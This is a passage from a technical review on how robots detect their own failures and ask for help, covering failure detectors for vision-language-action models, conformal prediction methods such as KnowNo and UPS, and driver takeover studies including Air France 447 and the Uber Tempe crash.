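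The evidence from the physical robot is weaker. Over 151 attempts, the Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always reporting each task's final success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. A robot would not have those rates in advance, but the scores don't show that its estimates were any better than a constant.

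SentryVLA, a monitor from Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), measures how far the policy's internal state is from the states recorded in normal runs. How well it detected failures depended heavily on the tasks. With $\pi_0$ on new tasks, its AUROC was 97% in a set of simulated tasks with varied objects but 58% in a set that tested spatial relationships. A detector from *SAFE* reached 93% and 51% on the same two sets. Lyu and colleagues note that their monitor may miss failures that resemble normal runs.

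SentryVLA tested its monitor on a UR5 robot arm for one danger, reaching towards the edge of the workspace. The arm's protective stop triggered in all 20 trials without the monitor, but with it the robot paused in time in 16 of 20. A separate part of SentryVLA samples ten movements and picks the one it predicts to be closest to an expert's. This raised success in simulation from 56% to 73% without human help, so risk estimates can also prevent some failures directly.

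Lee and Har's method imitates an ensemble without training one. They make four copies of a VLA, add small random changes to the weights of each, and measure how much the copies' movements differ from one another and from the original's. All versions start from the same random noise, and only the original controls the robot. If the training data make clear what to do, small changes in the weights should have little effect on the movements.

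Across the 12 sets of altered tasks, with 500 attempts in each, the perturbed copies had an average AUROC of 87%, compared with 81% for the spread among sampled actions and 74% for the novelty detector. On a real arm trained to pick up a green cup and tested with a black one, the novelty detector scored 95% and the perturbed copies 86%. The perturbed copies need no failures for training, but Lee and Har used ten failed attempts to choose how strongly to perturb the weights on the real arm. Tripling the chosen strength would have reduced the AUROC from 75% to 40%.

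### Whether the warning comes in time

A detector can get a high AUROC only because failed attempts last longer. In many simulated benchmarks, an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one continues until the time limit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a median of 13 planning steps for successes and 28 for failures in one such benchmark. Counting the steps predicted failure with an AUROC of 100%. When detectors could use only the first five steps, their AUROCs were between 44% and 63%.

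Elapsed time is still useful to a working robot, as *EgoOddball* (2026) points out, but a timer can supply it. Comparisons should therefore observe successes and failures for the same length of time. Both *SAFE* and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest. Lee and Har use the highest score in each attempt, which gives longer attempts more chances to score high, so length may explain some of their results.

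The usual measure of warning time, how far through a failed attempt the alarm comes, can also mislead. Lee and Har report that alarms came 56% of the way through on average. In a failed attempt of 28 planning steps, that is about step 16, when a typical successful attempt would already be over. The robot may have made the mistake that caused the failure, such as dropping a cup, long before then.

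*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an alarm as early only if it comes no later than the start of the failure. The start is the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no clear mistake, when a person would take over. Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, marked these moments in recordings for about one cent per failed attempt.

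One failure detector reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, but learns only from the part of a failed attempt before the failure starts. The stated reason is that training on later steps teaches a detector to recognise failures that have already happened.

Their main measure is the share of failures the detector catches early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Alarms unrelated to the outcome would score about 20%. The table compares their detector with one from *SAFE* on two policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T, using tasks new to both detectors.

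| Test on new tasks | Latent probing | *SAFE* |
|---|---|---|
| Long simulated tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 48% | 35% |
| Long simulated tasks, GR00T | 47% | 51% |
| New tasks similar to training | 40% | 40% |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 47% | 41% |
| Entirely new skills | 39% | 30% |
| Real robot | 26% | 25% |

Training on the period before failure seems to help most when the new tasks differ most from the old ones. On the real robot, though, neither detector did much better than chance on a new task, while latent probing scored 48% on familiar tasks.

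Late alarms are common elsewhere too. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), only 7% to 38% of alarms came before the failure started, depending on the detector and the tasks. A late alarm can still limit the damage, but the person may find the cup already broken. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to gain time by predicting the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

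The next table compares the methods. The AUROCs come from different robots, tasks and observation periods, so they can't rank the methods.

| Method | Data needed | Evidence on warning time | New tasks or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Successes and failures | Some alarms before the failure | AUROC 78% on average in simulation |
| Karli and colleagues | A label for every step | First request at step 5.6 of about 15 | Less accurate with new layouts and objects |
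| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | Successes and failures | Not measured from the start of failure | AUROC 83% with $\pi_0$, 68% on a real arm |
| Huang and colleagues | Successes, plus a smaller set with failures | Estimates tested at fixed points in the attempt | Recalibrated for each set of altered tasks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Successes for the monitor | 16 of 20 timely pauses at the workspace edge | AUROC 58% to 97% |
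| Lee and Har | Successes, plus a few failures for tuning | Alarm 56% of the way through | AUROC 64% to 96% |
| Godwin | Successes and failures | Estimates tested at steps 130 and 260 | Same tasks, new starting positions |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Successes, and failures with a marked start | Counts only alarms before or at the start | Early-detection score 26% to 48% |

An engineer with few recorded failures could reasonably start by measuring how far the robot's current run is from normal runs, a method that did well on some narrow tasks. For a robot that will meet new tasks, a small network trained on the robot's failures looks more promising, if the engineer tests how early it raises alarms.

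### Confident errors and rare failures

Self-assessment is least reliable when a policy applies a memorised movement to a changed scene. In one of Lee and Har's tests, someone had moved the plate meant for a bowl, and the robot put the bowl where the plate used to be. The perturbed copies usually gave warning of failure in that set of tasks. In another set with moved objects, the policy succeeded only 21% of the time, yet the best detector had an AUROC of 64%. The spread among sampled actions had an AUROC of 48%, perhaps because the samples all had the same wrong movement.

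An average such as the Brier score can hide a few overconfident failures. If a robot reports a 99.9% chance of success and then fails, it adds almost 1 to the sum behind the Brier score. The same failure adds 6.9 to the sum behind log loss, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. In one set of altered tasks, VLAConf's estimates for $\pi_{0.5}$ had a very good Brier score of 0.025 but a log loss of 0.31. Huang and colleagues suggest that a few overconfident failures caused high log losses under some changes, such as different lighting.

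One remedy is to show the detector such changes in advance. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains detectors on attempts with altered scenes and instructions, which made them more reliable under similar changes. Training in simulation and then calibrating on a physical robot even worked better than training on physical attempts, which is more expensive. But someone still has to anticipate the kind of change.

As policies improve, they produce fewer failures to learn from. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, one VLA failed in only 26 of 600 attempts. Small samples leave gaps that an average can hide. In a two-cup task in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the best monitor detected all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first. Its AUROC was 70%, with an interval from 49% to 90%, so it might have been no better than guessing.

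Rare failures also make each alarm less trustworthy. If a share $\pi$ of attempts fail, and a detector catches a share $\beta$ of the failures and raises a false alarm in a share $\alpha$ of the successes, then Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

A detector might catch 80% of failures and raise a false alarm in 10% of successes. If half of all attempts fail, as in the Franka recordings, 89% of its alarms are correct. If only 2% of attempts fail, 14% of its alarms are correct, and the rest call the operator to attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

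## Can a robot's requests for help come with a statistical guarantee?

A robot that uses a confidence score to decide when to ask for help needs a threshold. ThriftyDAgger's user sets the threshold by choosing how often the robot may ask, which doesn't limit how often it fails. With conformal prediction, the engineer chooses an acceptable error rate instead. The method then uses past cases to calculate a threshold that keeps errors below that rate, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. This works with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one.

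### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the kitchen robot with two bowls on the counter has a model that gives each possible next step a probability. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, turns these probabilities into a set of plausible steps. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe:

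1. Collect $n$ calibration cases that the model did not see in training, with the right answer for each.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Choose an error rate $\epsilon$ and sort the scores. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

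With 400 cases and an error rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st smallest score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. It would keep both bowls if the plastic one had 48% and the metal one 41%, but only the plastic one if they had 90% and 6%.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new case's score among the 400 old ones. If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st smallest old score is therefore at least 341/401, just over 85%, and whenever that happens the right answer is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but if they are poor, the threshold has to be so loose that many wrong options also pass, and the robot asks for help more often.

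The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A particular set of 400 cases may be unusually easy by chance. The true coverage is the share of new cases whose prediction set contains the right answer, and for about 95% of calibration sets of this size, it lies between 81% and 88%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration cases enough for most purposes.

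### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues used this method in a system called KnowNo, described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which lettered option is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as that option's confidence score. If exactly one option meets the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the options that met the threshold to a person, who picks one.

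The researchers calibrated KnowNo with 400 cases and raised the threshold so that the target error rate would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. For a 15% target, this means setting the threshold at roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

In simulation, a robot arm moved bowls and blocks after vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks". KnowNo stayed close to its 85% target for three kinds of ambiguity. A simpler method, which added options until the model's probabilities summed to the target, did not consistently reach 85%. The next table gives the results with physical robots. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because the language model was Google's PaLM 2 and a better one should leave fewer options in the set.

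| | Sorting toy food | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Trials with a request for help | 92% | 67% |
| Task completed if the robot never asks | 38% | 51% |

In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the plan.

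Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, without the physical robot. The model was biased towards options D and E. It still reached a right plan in 87% of cases, but it needed help in 86%.

Sorting food takes several steps. Errors add up over these steps, and each action affects the next situation, so a separate guarantee for each step does not guarantee the whole task. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. If the right actions in a three-step task got probabilities of 90%, 35% and 80%, the task's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

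The robot applies the resulting threshold at every step. If the worst step of a new task passes, all the others do too, so the set contains the right option at every step. One hard step gives a task a high score, so the threshold has to be lenient. This helps explain why the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The calibration sequences also contain only situations that follow correct actions, so the guarantee doesn't cover recovery from an action that went wrong.

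### Telling ambiguity from inability

With KnowNo, a robot can ask which bowl the user wants, but the method can't detect that the robot is unable to lift either one. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS).

A diffusion policy first proposes ten movements. A network called a world model then predicts what the cameras would show for each one. A Gemini model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, and the program merges descriptions that mean the same and adds "none of the above" as an option. Another Gemini model gives each option a probability, and the conformal threshold determines which options stay in the set.

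| Options left in the set | Interpretation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One movement | The robot is confident | Carry it out |
| Two or more options | The instruction is ambiguous | Ask a question, update the instruction and check again |
| Only "none of the above" | The policy is incapable | Ask a person to steer, and learn from the recording |

The robot also asks a question when the set contains one movement and "none of the above". Asking helps if the robot is unsure what the user wants, but not if it is unsure whether the block will go into the hole.

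When several options would be acceptable, KnowNo aims to keep at least one of them in the set, whereas UPS aims to keep all of them by scoring each calibration case by its least likely acceptable option. If the set contained only the left bin, the robot might put a cup there without finding out that the user preferred the right one.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the model was too confident when it rated the options directly. They have it first list the user's possible intentions $\theta$ with a probability for each, and then judge how well each option $y$ fits each intention:

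$$P(y) = \sum_\theta P(y\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

Suppose the user asks for a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. The user may be left-handed, so some of the probability now goes to "none of the above".

The researchers tested UPS on a Franka arm that had to put a cup into one of two bins or fit a block into one of two holes. They calibrated UPS for 85% coverage using 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 trials.

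| | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Steering without calibration | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| UPS | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| UPS after learning from interventions | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

With clear instructions, most of the gain came from choosing among imagined outcomes, and UPS added only one more success in 20. It added three when instructions were ambiguous and, for the cup, also cut the ambiguous trials in which the robot carried out a failed movement, from eight to two.

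People steered for 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when several networks disagree. In the block task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Each answer to a question counted as a single step, so the figures may understate how much people were interrupted.

The robot learns from interventions by training a small network to predict the difference between the person's movement and the policy's. It applies this correction to only five of its ten proposed movements, so that its old skills remain available. After this training, no cup trial ended in a request for a person to steer. But the robot carried out a failing movement in four of the 20 ambiguous trials, up from two, and in two of the 20 clear trials, up from one. These numbers are small, but a robot that asks for help less often can also fail more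 often without warning.

The evidence for the 85% guarantee is weaker than the success rates suggest. With 80 calibration cases, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 77% to 92%. According to the appendix of *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, the instructions in the cup trials came from the list used for calibration, and only the proposed movements were new, so the trials don't show how well UPS handles new wording. The guarantee also assumes that the world model predicts every outcome correctly, which is a lot to assume for a task as delicate as fitting a block into a hole.

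### Alarm limits from successful runs

KnowNo and UPS choose a response before the robot moves. FAIL-Detect, the system in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm during the movement if a score exceeds a limit set using only successful runs. It works with any score that rises when something unusual happens. The most consistent score came from a network that estimates how unlikely the current camera images and joint positions would be in a successful run.

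The simplest limit is a constant based on the highest score in each successful run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach conservative. If scores normally peak when the gripper closes, for example, a constant limit has to allow for that peak throughout the run.

FAIL-Detect instead lets the limit vary over time. It splits the successful runs into two groups and uses one to calculate the average score $\mu_t$ and the usual spread $s_t$ at each time step. For each run $j$ in the other group, it finds the largest excess over the average,

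$$D_j = \max_t \frac{\text{score}_{j,t}-\mu_t}{s_t}.$$

It then chooses $h$ so that 95% of these values lie below it, and raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds $\mu_t + h s_t$. Because each run contributes its largest excess, the 5% limit on false alarms applies to a whole successful run. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each step instead, a run of 50 steps with independent scores would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

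This guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so an alarm that never sounds would satisfy it. Xu and colleagues also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. It was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. These figures use the best-performing score in each test, and an engineer would not know in advance which score that would be.

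The limits held up in simulation when the researchers shifted a camera by ten centimetres. On the real robot, they started some runs with a crumpled towel or one in a new colour, and limits calibrated on ordinary runs sometimes flagged nearly all of these runs, including successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the changed setting helped, but someone must first notice the change and collect those runs.

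Real robots also provide few runs to calibrate on. For a 5% limit, the position $\lceil 0.95(n+1)\rceil$ exists only if $n$ is at least 19. In five of the eight calibrations listed for the real robot, Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 runs to set $h$. With 12 runs, even the largest excess observed guarantees only that at most 1 in 13 successful runs (7.7%) will set off an alarm. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) reuses this kind of limit and calls its error level approximate because it omits the correction for small samples.

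### Calibrating on failed tasks

A user usually cares more about whether the task succeeds than about whether a set contains the right option. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate directly on task failure. Their robot asks for help when it expects its next action to differ from an expert's by more than a threshold. Each request changes what happens next, so the threshold can't be chosen from recorded scores alone, and the robot has to repeat the calibration tasks with every candidate threshold.

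Suppose it fails $F$ of $N$ tasks with one candidate, and the user accepts a failure rate of $\epsilon$. The method calculates

$$\Pr(B \le F), \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}(N,\epsilon),$$

the chance of so few failures if the true rate were exactly $\epsilon$. It accepts the candidate if this chance is below $\delta/K$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a wrong certification and $K$ is the number of candidates. Of the accepted thresholds, it picks the one with the fewest requests. With 100 tasks, a 20% failure limit and $\delta$ = 5%, a single candidate may fail at most 13 times. With 20 candidates, each may fail at most nine times, because testing more of them gives luck more chances.

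In simulation, the method reached its target in 11 of 12 combinations of VLA and task set, and missed the other by about one percentage point. With the VLA $\pi_0$-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0%. Asking for help equally often but at random moments gave only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from the timing of the requests.

The helper was another trained policy, and its mistakes counted as failures during calibration. The guarantee can therefore hold with an imperfect helper, as long as the helper performs as well in use as it did in calibration. But the target success rates were modest, between 35% and 80%. On long tasks, $\pi_0$-FAST asked for help at 66% of decision points and still succeeded only 43% of the time.

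The robot also stores the expert's corrections and consults them later. This changes its behaviour, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate on fresh tasks after each update. Recalibration is practical in a simulator, but on a physical robot, testing 20 candidate thresholds on 100 tasks each would require 2,000 runs with a helper standing by, repeated after every update.

### What the guarantee leaves out

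The error rate is an average over all cases, so a robot could meet its target while failing whenever it has to handle glass. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%, which still achieves 90% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage in every individual situation without further assumptions. An engineer can set separate thresholds for known groups, such as glass and metal objects, but each group then needs its own calibration cases.

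New cases must also resemble the old ones. Formally, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that changing their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). Robots easily violate this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that successive measurements are correlated, hardware wears, sensors drift and operators change their behaviour, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use. The false alarms with the crumpled towel show how much this can matter. The detector erred towards caution there, but the theory doesn't ensure that it always will.

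The methods tested here also count every error equally, so putting a cup in the wrong bin counts as much as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Angelopoulos and Bates point to an extension called risk control for mistakes that differ in severity, but the calibration cases would have to include the dangerous mistakes, which are rare. The test that Liu and colleagues use requires about 3,000 calibration tasks without any failure to certify, at 95% confidence, that a single threshold keeps the failure rate at or below 1 in 1,000 tasks.

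KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. In the kitchen tasks, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. If the person answered 5% of those requests wrongly, the guaranteed rate of correct plans would fall from 85% to about 82%.

### Thresholds that adapt

If conditions change, the robot can adjust its threshold as it works. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the error rate used to set the threshold after each case:

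$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \gamma\,(\epsilon - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the target, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and $\gamma$ = 0.01, a miss lowers $\epsilon_t$ by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the sets larger and the robot more likely to ask for help. Each success raises $\epsilon_t$ by 0.1 points.

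If $\epsilon_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every option and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and always misses. Either way, the next update pushes $\epsilon_t$ back, so it never leaves the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ cases then gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\epsilon\right| = \frac{|\epsilon_{T+1}-\epsilon_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

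This guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, however conditions change, but only over the long run. With a step size of $\gamma$ = 0.01, the bound is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1 point after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold move more after each error.

Later work tries to shorten the wait. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods without knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past predictions so the sets respond sooner, and keeps the long-run guarantee because the update rule stays the same. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much cumulative error requiring long-run coverage adds.

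Errors can cluster even when the long-run rate is correct. A robot with a 10% error target could fail at every task on one day and succeed at every task for the next nine days. The robot also has to learn after every task whether it was wrong, even when it didn't ask for help. The threshold tightens only after errors occur, which is acceptable for sorting cups into bins but not for carrying boiling water.

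## How quickly and how well do drivers take back control?

A well-timed request for help is useful only if the person can act on it. In the earlier example with three options, handing over was better than stopping only if the person failed less than 2% of the time. Most of the evidence on how people perform comes from car drivers in simulators, and much of it concerns how quickly they take back control.

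### From the alert to steady driving

Suppose a driver is playing a game on a tablet when the car sounds a takeover request. She has to notice the sound, look up, and understand what is around her. Then she has to decide whether to brake or change lanes, do it, and steady the car. These stages overlap, and her hands may reach the wheel before she knows why she has to take over.

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. Researchers often count an input as deliberate once the wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and preferred this definition to one based on touching the wheel. This was partly because the time drivers need to get their hands and feet in place changes little between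 situations, so it is a poor measure of how hard a situation is to understand.

Even with this definition, takeover time ends before the driver has steadied the car. A driver who brakes immediately without understanding the scene will still have a short takeover time.

### Faster but worse

In *“Take over!”*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h, and gave them a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch the road. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and an alert sounded. Half the drivers had five seconds before reaching the crash, and half had seven. A second group drove the same route by hand, without an alert.

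Drivers given five seconds acted sooner. Those who braked did so after 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 seconds in the seven-second group, and those who steered did so after 2.3 seconds, compared with 3.7. But the five-second group also braked more often and checked their mirrors less. Three of them were so overwhelmed that they made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was empty, but they could not know that without looking.

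For drivers returning from the tablet task, peak acceleration, which includes hard braking and sharp steering, averaged 6.8 m/s² with five seconds' notice and 5.7 with seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. Manual drivers averaged 2.9 and 1.8. So drivers returning from the tablet with seven seconds' notice were rougher than manual drivers with five. The manual groups were small, with five and eight people in the analysis, but the gap is large. Two extra seconds did not make up for the manual drivers' existing knowledge of the traffic around them.

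Researchers have not agreed on a measure of takeover quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, from steering angle to heart rate. A common one is the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre, but a driver can score well on it by braking hard, which may endanger the vehicle behind.

### Air France 447

A pilot made the same kind of fast but poor takeover on 1 June 2009, with far worse consequences. An Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings became inconsistent. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot at the controls announced within about two seconds that he was flying the aircraft.

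He then pulled the nose up, reaching an angle of 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain, who had been on a rest break, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

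The aircraft had been flying steadily when the pilots took over, and the false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The pilots needed only to hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust. But the BEA concluded that surprise played a major part in their actions, and that they had no training in flying manually at high altitude. The crew knew immediately that the autopilot was off, but not why, because the cockpit displays showed no clear message that the speeds disagreed. This is close to the situation Bainbridge had warned about, in which a person out of practice takes over just as the job becomes unusual.

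This crew needed an explanation, and ideally a machine that held the aircraft steady while they worked out what had happened. A louder or earlier alarm would probably not have helped them much.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. It used 520 takeover times, each the mean or median for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Most were near two or three seconds, and a few were much higher. Because these are group figures, individual drivers vary even more.

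The 19.79 seconds came from an experiment in which the request started a 60-second countdown. The drivers could surely have acted faster, but they had no reason to. Takeover time therefore depends on how hurried drivers are as well as how fast they can act. With plenty of time, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they touch the controls, which is what a safety engineer would want. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a short takeover time as a design goal in itself.

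In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing was wrong and they were under no time pressure. The drivers had been either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. Claims Journal (2017) reports that the simulated speed was 70 miles an hour and that responses took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, puts the median effect of removing time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on how busy the driver was.

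The driver who took 25.7 seconds to resume control might have done so in five if there had been a crash ahead. But a car that hands over at planned motorway exits will regularly have drivers this slow, and it has to keep driving until they are ready. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) therefore recommends that designers consider the whole range of times, not only the average.

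Published average takeover times also leave out participants who never react before the simulated collision, because they have no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes the averages too low, and that their analysis can't be used to estimate crash risk or determine how much notice is safe.

### Test drivers on public roads

Takeovers on real roads look much faster than those in the experiments. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the experimental figure.

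The difference has a lot to do with who was driving. The road cases came from companies testing automated cars, and a test driver is trained and paid to watch the road. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, 73% of the averages were for drivers who were doing something else when the request came. The companies also reported their own times and may not all have started and stopped the clock at the same events.

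Simulators introduce their own errors, which can make takeover times look too long or too short. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, so participants may hurry less than they would on a road. But 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster in their second takeover than in their first. Only five of the studies used a real car. Simulator results are probably more reliable on whether something slows drivers down than on how many seconds they need. Neither kind of data covers the owner of an automated car who is watching a film and has not had a takeover request for months.

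An average for test drivers is also a poor guide to what happens when one of them stops watching. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and each change erased the movement history it needed to predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

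The operator's job was to notice such dangers without an alert. She had been looking at her phone. She glanced up about a second before the crash and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

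The average test driver needs 1.14 seconds to respond, so an alert 0.2 seconds before a crash is useless. If the car had sounded an alert as soon as it detected an object it could not classify, the operator would have had slightly more notice than Gold's five-second group. The Air France crew noticed immediately that they had control but did not understand the situation, whereas the operator in Tempe had no useful signal that anything was wrong.

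### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments, which isolates the effect of one factor at a time.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer rather than shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed rather than open with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic rather than none | +0.49 s |
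| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert each rest on five studies or fewer.

Holding a device delays a driver's takeover far more than looking at one. Moving the arms from a tablet to the steering wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the alert, so Zhang and colleagues suggest mounting any screen in the car and forbidding handheld tasks if takeover requests can be urgent. Tasks that occupy only the mind or ears had no significant effect on average takeover times.

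The type of alert matters mainly because a driver absorbed in a film can miss an icon on the dashboard. Once there is a sound or vibration, adding signals helps little. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, drivers watching a video took between 1.9 and 2.4 seconds to take back control, whichever of the seven combinations of light, sound and vibration was used. Alerts that indicate where the danger is don't shorten takeover times, though they might help drivers choose a better manoeuvre.

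Dense traffic makes the decision harder. In another experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic, and older drivers were about as fast. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age, even when comparing people around 20 with people around 70. Reactions slow with age, but older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly and getting less absorbed in other tasks. However, in one experiment where everyone was reading, older drivers took 4.3 seconds and younger drivers took 3.6. Few studies include anyone over 80.

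Drowsiness is harder to study, and many papers in the meta-analysis didn't record it. A driver whose eyes are closed during an experiment may be wide awake. One experiment gave tired and alert drivers five seconds' notice to take over, and the tired drivers braked harder, steered worse and were more likely to crash.

Drivers with no other task may still not be ready to take over. Azimi and colleagues had 38 drivers take over in a simulator after chatting, doing a memory task or only monitoring the car. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car blocking a lane. The researchers timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the hazard was behind them or the car had stopped. With no side task, this took about 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. Unlike a crashed car, a pedestrian may change direction, so the driver has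 to keep watching. The side tasks changed the duration by less than half a second on average, though the margin of error was more than two seconds either way.

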